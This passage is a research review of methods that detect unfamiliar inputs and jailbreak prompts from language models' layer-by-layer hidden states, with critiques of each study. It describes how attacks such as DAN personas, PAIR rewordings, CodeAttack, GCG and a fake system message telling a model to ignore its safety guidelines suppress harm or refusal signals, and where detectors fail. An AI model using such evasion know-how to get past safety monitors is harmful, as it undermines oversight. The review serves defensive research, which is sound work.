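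The paired design also makes the task easier than detection. Each odd sentence is paired with a normal one of about the same length and vocabulary, so most other influences on the score cancel out. A detector has to work from a single sentence with no normal version for comparison, and the sentence's score depends on its length and how common its words are.

### How smoothly does each layer transform its input?

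*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) presents BLOOD, a method that examines the step from one layer to the next instead of the hidden state at each layer. The hypothesis is that training makes these steps smooth for familiar inputs, meaning that a small change in the hidden state going in causes only a small change in the one coming out.

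The measure uses the Jacobian $J_\ell$, a table of how strongly each number in the next hidden state responds to each number in the current one. BLOOD squares all the entries and adds them up:

$$\phi_\ell(x)=\lVert J_\ell(h_\ell)\rVert_F^2=\sum_i\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial (h_{\ell+1})_i}{\partial (h_\ell)_j}\right)^2$$

If each hidden state had only two numbers and the four responses were 1, 0.5, 0 and 2, the score would be the sum of their squares, 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 4 = 5.25. A higher score means a rougher step and a more suspicious input.

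The BLOOD score differs from displacement. If a layer added the same large vector to every hidden state, the displacement would be large, but the BLOOD score would be the same as if the layer had added nothing.

Computing the whole table is slow because each hidden state has hundreds of numbers, so Jelenić and colleagues estimate the sum. They draw two random vectors $v$ and $w$, compute $(w^\top J_\ell v)^2$, and average the result over 50 draws. On average, this estimate equals the exact sum. They tried one version that averages the score over all layers and another that uses only the last step.

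The main test used RoBERTa and another language model, ELECTRA, trained on eight text-classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. The unfamiliar texts came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large and varied collection. In 10 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the last-step version beat all six rival methods that also needed no training data. Most of those 10 combinations used ELECTRA.

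Mahalanobis distance did better than BLOOD in 15 of the 16, but unlike BLOOD, it needs the classifier's training data. BLOOD did worst on news topics with RoBERTa, where its last-step version had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.83 for Mahalanobis distance.

Harder tests show when the method works. These are the AUROCs for ELECTRA, with the classifier's own confidence in its top answer as a simple alternative:

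| Test | BLOOD, last step | Classifier's confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, all categories | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Patents, two categories | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| New topics | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| New source of reviews | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

For the new topics, Jelenić and colleagues trained classifiers on half of a set of newsgroups and tested them on the other half. For the new source, they trained on film reviews and tested on Yelp reviews. BLOOD scored highest on the Yelp reviews, but its 0.59 is not far above guessing. The confidence score did worse than guessing because the classifiers were more accurate on the Yelp reviews than on the film reviews, as the Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues.

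BLOOD detected unfamiliar texts less well when the patent task was reduced to two categories. Jelenić and colleagues attribute this to how training changes the model. In most cases, training altered the hidden states of familiar texts more than those of unfamiliar ones, and smoothed the steps between layers for the familiar texts. Difficult tasks required larger adjustments to RoBERTa than easy ones, and these adjustments also made the steps rougher for unfamiliar texts, which widened the difference.

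If this explanation is right, the signal comes partly from training a classifier on one narrow task. A general-purpose chatbot is trained on a very wide range of text, so it has no boundary as sharp between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. These experiments don't show that BLOOD would work on a chatbot.

### Image classifiers: one layer or several?

Image classifiers also build up a representation layer by layer, and researchers have tested more of them, under more kinds of distribution shift, than language models. The results help in deciding what to try on text, but they can't establish how language models behave.

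In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of vision model, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They passed the hidden state at each layer through the model's own final step, much as the logit lens does for text, and treated low confidence in the top class as a sign of an unfamiliar image. The ordinary images came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the unfamiliar ones came from four other collections. For most models, the final layer was best at detecting unfamiliar images, and earlier layers beat it only occasionally and by small margins.

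Averaging the confidence from several layers worked better, at least in some models. Combinations of three to six layers did best, and larger ones tended to add noise. To choose a combination without needing unfamiliar images, Meza De la Jara and colleagues score a set of ordinary images with each candidate and take the one whose scores are most concentrated.

The metric is FPR95, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. Ordinary images count as positives, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images accepted as ordinary when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones. In two smaller CLIP models, combining layers reduced FPR95 from 45.6% to 29.0% and from 42.3% to 30.7%. In a larger one, it barely changed, from 37.2% to 37.1%. Despite the overall drop in the second smaller model, its FPR95 rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on one of the four collections.

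According to Meza De la Jara and colleagues, layers are worth combining when they hold different information but still broadly agree on the class. The smaller CLIP models fit this description. In ordinary supervised classifiers, the class probabilities read from early layers are nearly equal, so these layers contribute little to an average.

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, are more optimistic about single layers and argue that mid-level features can serve as detectors in their own right. They did not use the model's final step to read the hidden layers. Instead, they combined the raw values $a_\ell^i$ at each layer into an energy score,

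$$E_\ell(x)=-\log\sum_i e^{a_\ell^i(x)}$$

and compared it with the same score computed from the classifier's final outputs. In a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best hidden layer raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.90 for images similar to the training data and from 0.91 to 0.96 for very different ones. The advantage was often larger for altered versions of familiar images. For changes in brightness, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.83.

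Guglielmo and Masana make clear that these figures depend on choices made using the test images. They chose the best layer by how well each one separated those images. They also used them to decide whether high or low energy should count as unfamiliar, because some layers gave the opposite of the expected result. An operator couldn't make either choice without examples of the inputs to be detected. When Guglielmo and Masana combined the energies from all layers without this information, the best of three methods reached 0.85 on similar images and 0.89 on very different ones, slightly worse than the final outputs alone.

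The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One applies the model's final step to early layers, which it was not designed for, and this may hide information that the raw values contain. The other chooses layers after seeing the results, which overstates what a working detector could achieve. The results also depend on the model. Guglielmo and Masana's best hidden layer beat the final outputs in 6 of 8 tests on ResNets but in only 4 of 8 on a vision transformer, the architecture closest to a language model. Neither study found a layer that works best for every kind of shift.

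The text results differ again. Li and colleagues found that the last layer was worse than the one before it for detecting odd words, but they fitted a separate Gaussian to each layer and used models that had no classification task. The best layer depends on the measure and on what the final layer was trained to do, so a result from one setting is a poor guide to another.

### Does the path hold anything that the endpoint does not?

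Some of the same researchers later studied an image's whole path through the layers in *Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2026). Their score is based on the observation that two images can take different paths and still end up with similar final hidden states.

1. For each class, average the training images' hidden states at every layer. This gives the typical route for, say, cats.
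2. For each training image, subtract the typical route of its class. What remains is the image's own deviation at each layer.
3. Train a small network to predict the deviation at the next layer from the deviation at the current one.
4. For a new image, use the route of the class the model appears to favour at the end. Add up the squared prediction errors across the layers, giving more weight to errors where predictions are normally accurate.

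They use the path score to correct an existing detector, not to replace it. They first remove the part of the score that the existing detector already predicts, then add 0.3 times the remainder. Any improvement therefore comes from information the existing detector lacks.

The main evaluation covers 38 models and five benchmarks. In the 152 combinations where detection wasn't already close to perfect, adding the path score to a strong detector called Mahalanobis++ improved FPR95 in 131, by 4.3 percentage points on average. Adding random scores in a smaller comparison made it slightly worse. The benefit depended on how different the unfamiliar images were:

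| Existing detector | FPR95, similar images | FPR95, very different images |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9% → 40.8% | 24.8% → 19.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.6% → 38.0% | 24.1% → 13.7% |
| X-Mahalanobis | 46.2% → 45.5% | 22.4% → 18.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 51.9% → 46.6% | 29.2% → 18.5% |

X-Mahalanobis already draws on several layers, which probably explains why it gained least. De la Jara and colleagues suggest that the model often assigns a new but similar kind of image to a plausible class, and that the image's representations then follow that class's usual path through the layers. A fluent jailbreak might pose the same problem for a path-based detector, although the image experiments don't test this.

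The path score's effect also depended on architecture. Combined with Relative Mahalanobis, it cut FPR95 by 17 points in a ResNet-50, but it made detection slightly worse in Swin-B when combined with the nearest-neighbour detector. Two transformers, both with 12 blocks, improved by 21 and 10 points with the same combination, so depth alone does not explain the differences.

To check that the paths are real, the study tested whether the deviation at one layer predicted the next layer's deviation better for the same image than for a different one. It did in all 16 comparisons. But prediction worked even better backwards, from later layers to earlier ones, so De la Jara and colleagues do not interpret the path as a process unfolding in time. They also point out that the path can preserve information that later layers discard, but can't add any that was absent from the earlier hidden states.

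The method needs labelled classes to define a normal route. An open-ended prompt to a language model has no such label, so a developer who wanted to apply the method there would have to find a substitute.

### Typos and the number of active concepts

A study of language models from 2026 counts how many internal concepts an input activates. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

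$$z=\text{ReLU}(Wh+b),\qquad \hat h=Dz$$

The matrix $W$ and offset $b$ turn the hidden state $h$ into a list $z$ of concept strengths, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. The matrix $D$ then turns $z$ into $\hat h$, an approximation of $h$. Training rewards accurate approximations and penalises the total strength of the concepts, so most entries of $z$ are zero for any token. Researchers call the entries concepts because many respond to something recognisable, though Suresh and colleagues do not rely on this.

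If an input is unfamiliar, the autoencoder should need more concepts to describe its hidden states, rebuild them less accurately, or both. An energy score, unrelated to the one for images, combines the two:

$$F(h)=\frac{\lVert h-Dz\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and $p_i$ is the share of that data on which concept $i$ is active. Rare concepts count for more. A concept that is active 1% of the time adds about 4.6 for each unit of strength, while one that is active half the time adds nothing.

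It's hard to say what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet, so Suresh and colleagues trained a small model of 25 million parameters on simple, typo-free children's stories, using single characters as tokens. They then misspelled a growing share of the words in new stories. The number of active concepts at layer 6 of 8 rose almost linearly with that share, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo.

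Adding typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, produced a similar increase at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. With typos in 5% of the words, the model's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. Typos can therefore change both a model's internal activity and its answers without any attacker.

The score separates lightly altered texts from clean ones less clearly. In the small model, energy scores for stories with typos in 20% of the words overlapped considerably with those for clean stories. The scores barely correlated with Mahalanobis distance on the same stories (absolute correlation below 0.09), which suggests that two measures of unfamiliarity can pick out different inputs.

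The same study links jailbreaks to excess concepts, but it compares successful jailbreaks with failed ones, not with harmless prompts. Suresh and colleagues ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and found the 100 concepts most correlated with success. At the prompt's last token, successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of these concepts and failed ones 5.3. Some difference was inevitable because they had selected the concepts for their correlation with success. Successful jailbreaks also activated more concepts in total, which is better evidence for the link.

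They then trained the model to make its concept strengths on successful jailbreaks resemble the average for failed ones. The success rate on 1,988 new prompts fell from 46% to 7%, and refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful did not increase. This links activity at layer 19 to whether the model complies. It doesn't show that the jailbreaks worked because they were unfamiliar, since training a model to reproduce its own hidden states from refusals could make it refuse for other reasons.

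A similar doubt applies to a parallel experiment on error-filled speech transcripts. Training the model to treat the transcripts like clean text raised its accuracy on them from 49% to 58%. But accuracy on the clean text also rose, from 60% to 68%, so the training evidently did more than correct for unfamiliarity.

For Llama, all of this evidence comes from one layer out of 32. It gives some indication of how cleanly a hidden state breaks down into known concepts at that layer, but does not show whether anything formed late or changed abruptly.

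### Shuffled text and intrinsic dimension

Another line of research produces a full layer profile by measuring intrinsic dimension at each layer. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions needed to describe it locally. A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two. Hidden states with 4,096 numbers each typically have an intrinsic dimension in the tens.

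Researchers estimate it from distances between neighbouring points. In the simplest version, they compare each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour, $r_{i,2}$, with the distance to its nearest, $r_{i,1}$:

$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}\right)}$$

In a space with many directions, the two nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away, so the ratio is close to 1. The estimated dimension is 2 if the ratio's logarithm averages 0.5, and 10 if it averages 0.1.

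Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, computed this profile for five models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. At every layer, they estimated the dimension of the set of last-token representations from 10,000 short passages. In four models, the dimension peaked between about layer 6 or 7 and layer 20 of 32, by which point the peak was mostly over. In the fifth, the peak came between layers 17 and 23. When they shuffled the words, the peak largely disappeared. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced the peak on ordinary Wikipedia text and found a second one near the end in some models.

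Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that shuffling raised the peak instead. They measured the dimension across all 1,024 tokens of a single prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues had taken one token from each of many passages. Tokens in a coherent prompt share a subject, so their hidden states are related and take up fewer directions. Shuffling breaks those relations, which raises the dimension. Across many unrelated passages, much of the variety comes from what each passage means, so the dimension falls when shuffling destroys that meaning.

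The choice of estimator can also reverse a result. According to *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024), a measure that allows for curved surfaces varied more from layer to layer on coherent text than on shuffled text, while the reverse was true for a measure that counts only straight directions. A claim that odd text raises or flattens the profile is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which set of points and which estimator were used.

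Viswanathan and colleagues' version of the layer profile can be computed from a single prompt, so a detector can use it. They trained a simple classifier on the 32-layer profile from Llama 3 8B to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The classifier was right 90–94% of the time on three datasets, compared with 53–80% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to screen prompts.

Unfamiliarity may account for part of this. Even in the early layers of the four models examined, a prompt's intrinsic dimension correlated closely with how badly the model predicted the prompt's tokens. In one of the three datasets, the harmless examples were passages from the Pile, a general collection of documents, so the classifier could have succeeded by distinguishing documents from prompts. It might therefore flag a garbled but harmless document.

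The estimate also needs many tokens. The main results use prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. With prompts of 100 to 500 tokens, accuracy was only 59–68% on the dataset where the classifier had reached 92%.

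## Do jailbreak prompts leave a mark across the layers?

Typos, rare words and unfamiliar subjects can all change a layer profile, so a jailbreak detector has to look for a change that they don't cause. That change depends on how jailbreaks work inside a model, and there are two main explanations. A jailbreak might move the model's representation of a harmful request closer to those of harmless ones, or it might weaken the signal that normally leads to a refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

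### Hidden harm or weakened refusal?

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) found support for the first explanation in Vicuna 13B. They computed a harm direction by averaging the differences between the hidden states of harmful questions and their harmless rewrites, taken at the last token of the question. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the hidden states of 24 kinds of jailbreak. Plain harmful questions had an average cosine of 0.55, and most of the successful jailbreaks had clearly lower values.

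However, a weak harm signal is neither necessary nor sufficient for a jailbreak to succeed. Asking for a Wikipedia article on the harmful topic worked 67% of the time, although the harm signal stayed fairly high. Removing the vowels from a question made the cosine negative but worked less than 20% of the time, perhaps because Vicuna didn't always understand the question.

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained probes to separate harmful from safe prompts at every layer of five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In the first ten layers or so, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. This is weak evidence that the jailbreaks deceived the models, because in Llama-2-7B the probes did not approach 99% accuracy on ordinary prompts until about layer 10. The last ten layers are more informative, and the results there differed across the seven jailbreak methods. The probes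 still classified prompts from DeepInception, which places the request inside nested fiction, as safe, but they classified prompts from AutoDAN and PAIR, which refine prompts automatically, as harmful.

In support of the second explanation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts markedly lower the cosine between the last token's hidden state and a refusal direction. But this direction, like the harm direction, is the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. The two directions differ mainly in which token's hidden state researchers use, so a study of one may partly measure the other.

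Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both. They took the harm direction from the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from the end of the template text that follows it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. At layer 27 of 32, successful prompts from three attacks had different combinations of the two signals:

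| Attack | Disguise | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | A persona without rules | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Rewording | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack | Computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Each explanation is therefore right for some attacks. The table seems to conflict with the results of He and colleagues, whose probes classified PAIR prompts as harmful. But when they translated two of their three kinds of probe direction into words, the harmful end gave "cannot" and "Sorry", so these probes may have been detecting refusal rather than harm.

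The harm signal also came back once the model began to answer. Chua and colleagues measured each attack at the response token where its signals peaked. Both signals were strong there for DAN and PAIR and moderate for CodeAttack, but the model was already complying by then.

Some jailbreak prompts resemble neither harmless prompts nor plain harmful ones. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply, and the result often reads as gibberish. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), GCG prompts had a median Mahalanobis distance of 7.1, compared with 2.7 for both harmless and plain harmful prompts. A detector of unfamiliar inputs could catch GCG prompts, but this result is weak evidence about whether it would catch fluent jailbreaks.

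### Does the harm signal build up with depth?

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, propose that the harm signal rises steadily through the layers for harmful prompts and stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. For each layer they compute a harm direction and the cosine between it and the last token's hidden state:

$$v_\ell\propto S_\ell^{-1}\big(\mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}\big),\qquad p_\ell(x)=\frac{h_\ell(x)\cdot v_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell(x)\rVert\,\lVert v_\ell\rVert}$$

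Here $\mu_\ell$ is the average hidden state of a group at layer $\ell$, and $S_\ell$ measures how much prompts vary within each group. Multiplying by $S_\ell^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which prompts in the same group differ a lot, for instance because of their length.

Their detector, HERALD, reduces the resulting layer profile to seven numbers: the final value, the average, the total rise, the curvature, the share of steps that go up, the first layer whose value exceeds a threshold (the onset), and the value at that layer. For example, suppose a five-layer model gives 0, 0.05, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.1. The total rise is 0.4, three of the four steps go up, and the onset is layer 4. A very small neural network then uses the seven numbers to classify the prompt.

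In Llama-3.1-8B, the signal for harmful prompts stayed near zero until about layer 8, then rose steadily to 0.4 or more. The average for harmless prompts stayed near zero throughout. Some gap is built in, since the directions are fitted to separate the two groups, so the informative part is how the gap grows with depth. The profile also varied with the kind of harm:

| Kind of prompt | Average onset layer | Share of steps going up |
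|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 7.4 | 0.83 |
| Violence | 9.1 | 0.81 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 0.75 |
| Direct harmful request | 14.2 | 0.79 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 0.58 |
| Harmless | – | 0.49 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt explain the steady rise for jailbreaks by the way the intent of these prompts is hidden at first and becomes clear gradually. But that describes the order of words in the prompt, while the profile follows a single token through the layers. Also, if the disguise delayed recognition, jailbreaks should cross the threshold later than direct requests. They cross it about seven layers earlier, possibly because the directions partly respond to the typical wording of jailbreaks.

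Most of what the detector uses is available at the last layer, and the profile's shape adds a little. Mohammad and Bayazıt report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the true-positive rate and equals 100 for a perfect detector. With hidden states from OLMo2-7B, the final value alone averaged 87.8 on eight benchmarks, and the full set of seven numbers averaged 89.3. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of jailbreak prompts, the final value scored 96.3 and the full set scored 98.4.

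With Llama-3.1-8B, HERALD wrongly flagged only 1.2% of prompts on average across seven harmless benchmarks, though it flagged 5.3% of the everyday instructions in Alpaca.

Two of the results are weaker than Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest. They write that HERALD beats all four guard models (separate models that screen prompts) on WildJailbreak, whichever model supplies the hidden states. Their figures support this only for OLMo2-7B. With hidden states from the other three models, HERALD scored 92.1 to 95.8, while the two best guard models scored 96.4 and 96.9.

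The other is a control that replaced the harm directions with random ones. Average F1 fell only to 77–80. Random directions can still pick up some of the harm signal, along with differences in length and style, so it's unclear how much of the full detector's score comes from recognising harm.

Mohammad and Bayazıt also tested whether the harm direction affects behaviour. They took 200 jailbreak prompts that the models would normally refuse and removed the direction from the hidden state at the layer where the signal rose fastest, typically between layers 14 and 18. Refusals by Llama-3.1-8B fell from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing it at layer 4 or layer 30 left refusals at 88% or more. The direction evidently matters for refusal, but it may encode a good deal of refusal as well as harm, because the harm and refusal directions are so similar at middle depths.

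### A signal that peaks and then falls

A student's exploratory study of a larger model found a different profile. Hoffend (2025), in the forum post *Jailbreaks Peak Early, Then Drop*, ran 300 sets of three prompts through the 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each set had a base prompt, a harmful variant and a paraphrase of the base. After each prompt Hoffend made the model process one extra token, a space, and recorded its hidden state at every layer. The signal is a difference between two cosine distances:

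$$D_\ell=d_\ell(\text{base},\text{variant})-d_\ell(\text{base},\text{paraphrase})$$

Subtracting the second distance is meant to remove differences that come from wording alone.

For the four categories of ordinary harmful requests, such as fraud and hacking, the signal peaked at about layers 74 to 77, then fell 6–13% before the output. For the 60 jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66, then fell 51%. Hoffend suggests that the model may recognise a jailbreak in the middle layers and that later processing then overrides this recognition.

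The choice of prompts may offer a simpler explanation. In the other categories, the base prompt is harmless and the variant is harmful. But in the one jailbreak set that Hoffend printed, the base prompt already asks how to break into a car, and the variant adds a fake system message telling the model to ignore its safety guidelines. The paraphrase asks how to get into a car without keys, which sounds like a question from a driver who is locked out.

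With a set like this, the signal can fall because the model gets better at recognising harm. Suppose the distance between the two break-in prompts stays at 0.30, while the distance from the base to the innocent-sounding paraphrase grows from 0.05 to 0.18. The signal then roughly halves, from 0.25 to 0.12, even though the model now distinguishes the burglar from the driver more clearly. It is unclear whether the other 59 sets have the same problem, because Hoffend offers the data only on request.

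Even taken at face value, the jailbreak signal does not disappear. Hoffend's own measure of suppression compares the first 21 layers with those after layer 50, and only one of the 300 sets counted as suppressed. Hoffend also points out that the study has no harmless prompts in jailbreak format, such as a fake system message followed by a question about baking bread. If such prompts produced the same profile, the drop would have nothing to do with safety.

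### Early separation, even without safety training

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, asked a more basic question: at which layers can a classifier tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts at all? They used eight models of 2.8 to 8 billion parameters. For each layer, they stacked the hidden states into a three-dimensional block of numbers, indexed by prompt $n$, token position $t$ and hidden-state entry $k$. They then approximated the block by a sum of 20 simple patterns:

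$$X_{ntk}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{20}a_{nr}\,b_{tr}\,c_{kr}$$

The numbers $a_{n1}$ to $a_{n,20}$ measure how strongly each pattern is present in prompt $n$. A small classifier used these 20 numbers to predict whether the prompt was a jailbreak.

Jailbreaks and ordinary requests were already reliably separable at early depths in every model. Three of the models were base models with no training to refuse, and another was a version of Llama with its refusals removed. In these four models, the difference can't come from a jailbreak defeating a refusal mechanism. It probably reflects the kind of text. The jailbreaks in the dataset are mostly personas, role-play and explicit orders to ignore the rules, which a reader can easily tell from ordinary requests. The dataset has no GCG or PAIR prompts.

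Kadali and Papalexakis trained a separate classifier for each layer, so their evidence is about what each layer contains, not how the representations change from one layer to the next. The average size of the hidden states was very similar for jailbreaks and harmless prompts, especially in Llama and Mistral, with only small local differences.

They then ran the model that had lost its refusals, skipping any layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got a proper answer. A jailbreak counted as stopped even if the response was repetitive or incoherent, so some of the success may come from breaking the model rather than making it safe. Skipping randomly chosen layers for comparison would have helped to tell the two apart.

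### How does uncertainty change along a prompt?

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured how uncertain a model's intermediate predictions are. Their method doesn't require training a classifier:

1. Pick eight evenly spaced layers.
2. At each of these layers, apply the logit lens to every token of the prompt. This gives a probability $p_t^{(\ell)}(v)$ for each word or word fragment $v$ that might come next.
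3. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities.
4. Stay at one layer and check whether the entropy tends to rise or fall from the first token to the last.

The entropy at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ is

$$H_t^{(\ell)}=-\sum_v p_t^{(\ell)}(v)\log p_t^{(\ell)}(v)$$

It is zero if the model puts all the probability on one continuation, and higher when many continuations are about equally likely.

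Nikolenko and colleagues compared static features, such as the mean or the maximum, which ignore the order of the tokens, with trend features, which depend on it. The most successful trend feature, monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in the "harmful" direction. Another, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of all token pairs in which entropy rises minus the share in which it falls.

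For example, suppose the entropies over five tokens are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, and falling entropy is the harmful direction. Three of the four steps go down, so monotonicity is 0.75. Of the ten pairs, nine fall and one rises, so $\tau$ is −0.8.

Entropy fell along harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B but rose in Gemma-7b. The direction that indicates harm therefore differs between models, and Nikolenko and colleagues set it from held-out examples. There is no classifier to train, but an operator still needs labelled harmful prompts to set the direction for each model.

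The main test combined three sets of harmful prompts (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) with two sets of harmless ones, UltraChat and part of WildJailbreak. A second test replaced the harmless sets with JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful requests. These are the average AUROCs at about 69% of each model's depth:

| Feature and harmless prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
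|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, main test | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's $\tau$, main test | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Monotonicity, lookalikes | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |
| Kendall's $\tau$, lookalikes | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.320 |

The main results are strong for such a simple score, but they don't show what the paper's title promises, for three reasons.

The trend runs from token to token at a fixed layer, so it isn't evidence of layerwise instability.

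Most of the harmful prompts are also plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether any of the prompts led a model to comply. The Llama and Gemma models they used are base models, so there was little safety training for a jailbreak to overcome.

The harmless lookalikes are the most serious problem. An AUROC below 0.5 means they usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful prompts. With Llama and StrongREJECT, the AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.09, so a random lookalike scored as more suspicious than a random harmful prompt about 91% of the time.

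Nikolenko and colleagues reply that this is a limit of the reference set. They treat the score as a comparison with a chosen set of harmless prompts, not an absolute measure of malice. They argue that most harmless prompts in normal use are routine requests, so the result does not imply more false alarms. They add that the lookalikes overlap with harmful prompts in subject and phrasing. One of their examples asks for an email prompting a user for login credentials, which may not be a harmless request. Another asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, which a hospital might have a legitimate reason to ask.

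The reply is reasonable for routine requests, but it doesn't fully explain the numbers. If the two groups merely overlapped, the AUROC would fall towards 0.5. A reversal means that the feature tracks some other property that the lookalikes have more of than the harmful requests do.

Prompt length is one possible explanation. In the layer-by-layer results for Llama, the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.930 at layer 0, before the model has done much processing. A longer prompt has more chances to contain a high value, so this feature could work by separating long prompts from short ones. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that length affects entropy and leave a comparison with simple measures of length and vocabulary to future work.

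The same results weaken the claim that the signal is concentrated in intermediate layers. In Llama, monotonicity had an AUROC of 0.931 at 12% of the depth and stayed between 0.926 and 0.947 until 81%. In Qwen it was still 0.929 near the last layer. Kendall's $\tau$ fits the claim better, at least in Llama, where it rose from about 0.60 in the early layers to 0.84 at 81% of the depth before falling back. Static features also did well in some places, such as mean entropy in Llama, which reached 0.912 near the last layer.

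### Following the response instead

Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal returns when the model starts to answer, and a detector can wait for it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, track hidden states while the model writes:

1. Choose the eight layers at which jailbreaks stand out most.
2. At each one, fit one bell curve to the hidden states of 8,000 harmless instructions and another to those of 10,000 harmful ones.
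3. For each new token of the response, subtract its squared Mahalanobis distance to the harmful group from its squared distance to the harmless group. A positive result means that the token is closer to the harmful group.
4. Average the result over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. Blend this with the running score so far.
5. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, pause and ask a language model whether the text is safe. In the main tests, the monitored model judges its own text.

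At the end of the prompt, the representations of jailbreaks often overlapped with those of harmless prompts. During the response, they moved towards the harmful group, almost at once in Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. Most attacks were detected within about 18 to 33 tokens. Detecting DeepInception took about 86, presumably because its nested story comes before any harmful detail.

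Liu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average success rate fell from 52% to 2% in Llama-2-7B and from 75% to 10% in Mistral-7B, with the other two models in between.

It's hard to tell how much of this result comes from the hidden states. Without the judge, the system raised the false-positive rate on harmless prompts by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the full system. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, the hidden states triggered the judge an average of 0.47 times per question. When Liu and colleagues ran the judge every 40 tokens regardless of the hidden states, the false-positive rate was the same as for the full system, but the extra time per response was about four times as long. They don't report how many attacks this version stopped. The clearest benefit of the hidden states is therefore speed,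 because they indicate when a slower check is worth running.

Like the entropy trend, the score follows change from token to token. It averages the eight layers together, which discards any pattern between them.

### Why do the studies find the signal at different depths?

| Study | Groups compared | Where the signal appears |
|---|---|---|
| Kadali and Papalexakis | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | From the early layers |
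| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Harmful and harmless prompts | From about layer 7 of 32 for jailbreaks, rising to the end |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | Harmful requests and ordinary chat | Reported at 69% of the depth, but present in Llama from 12% |
| Hoffend | A request with and without a fake system message, in the printed example | Highest at layer 66 of 80, then falling |
| Chua and colleagues | Three attacks, plain harmful requests and harmless prompts | Clearest around layer 27 of 32 |

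The disagreement is partly about what counts as the location of a signal, which could mean the layer where it starts, the layer where it peaks or the layer with the best classifier. The same jailbreak signal could easily start a quarter of the way through the layers and peak five sixths of the way through. Researchers also choose different layers in practice. The defence in *TERM* (2026) reads entropy at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while the model is answering, whereas Nikolenko and colleagues chose layer 22 for prompts to the base version.

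The studies may also have found different profiles, a steady rise and a late fall, because they measured different things. Mohammad and Bayazıt compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas Hoffend's jailbreak measure appears to compare two versions of the same harmful request. The models also differ in size (8 and 70 billion parameters), so the two profiles don't contradict each other.

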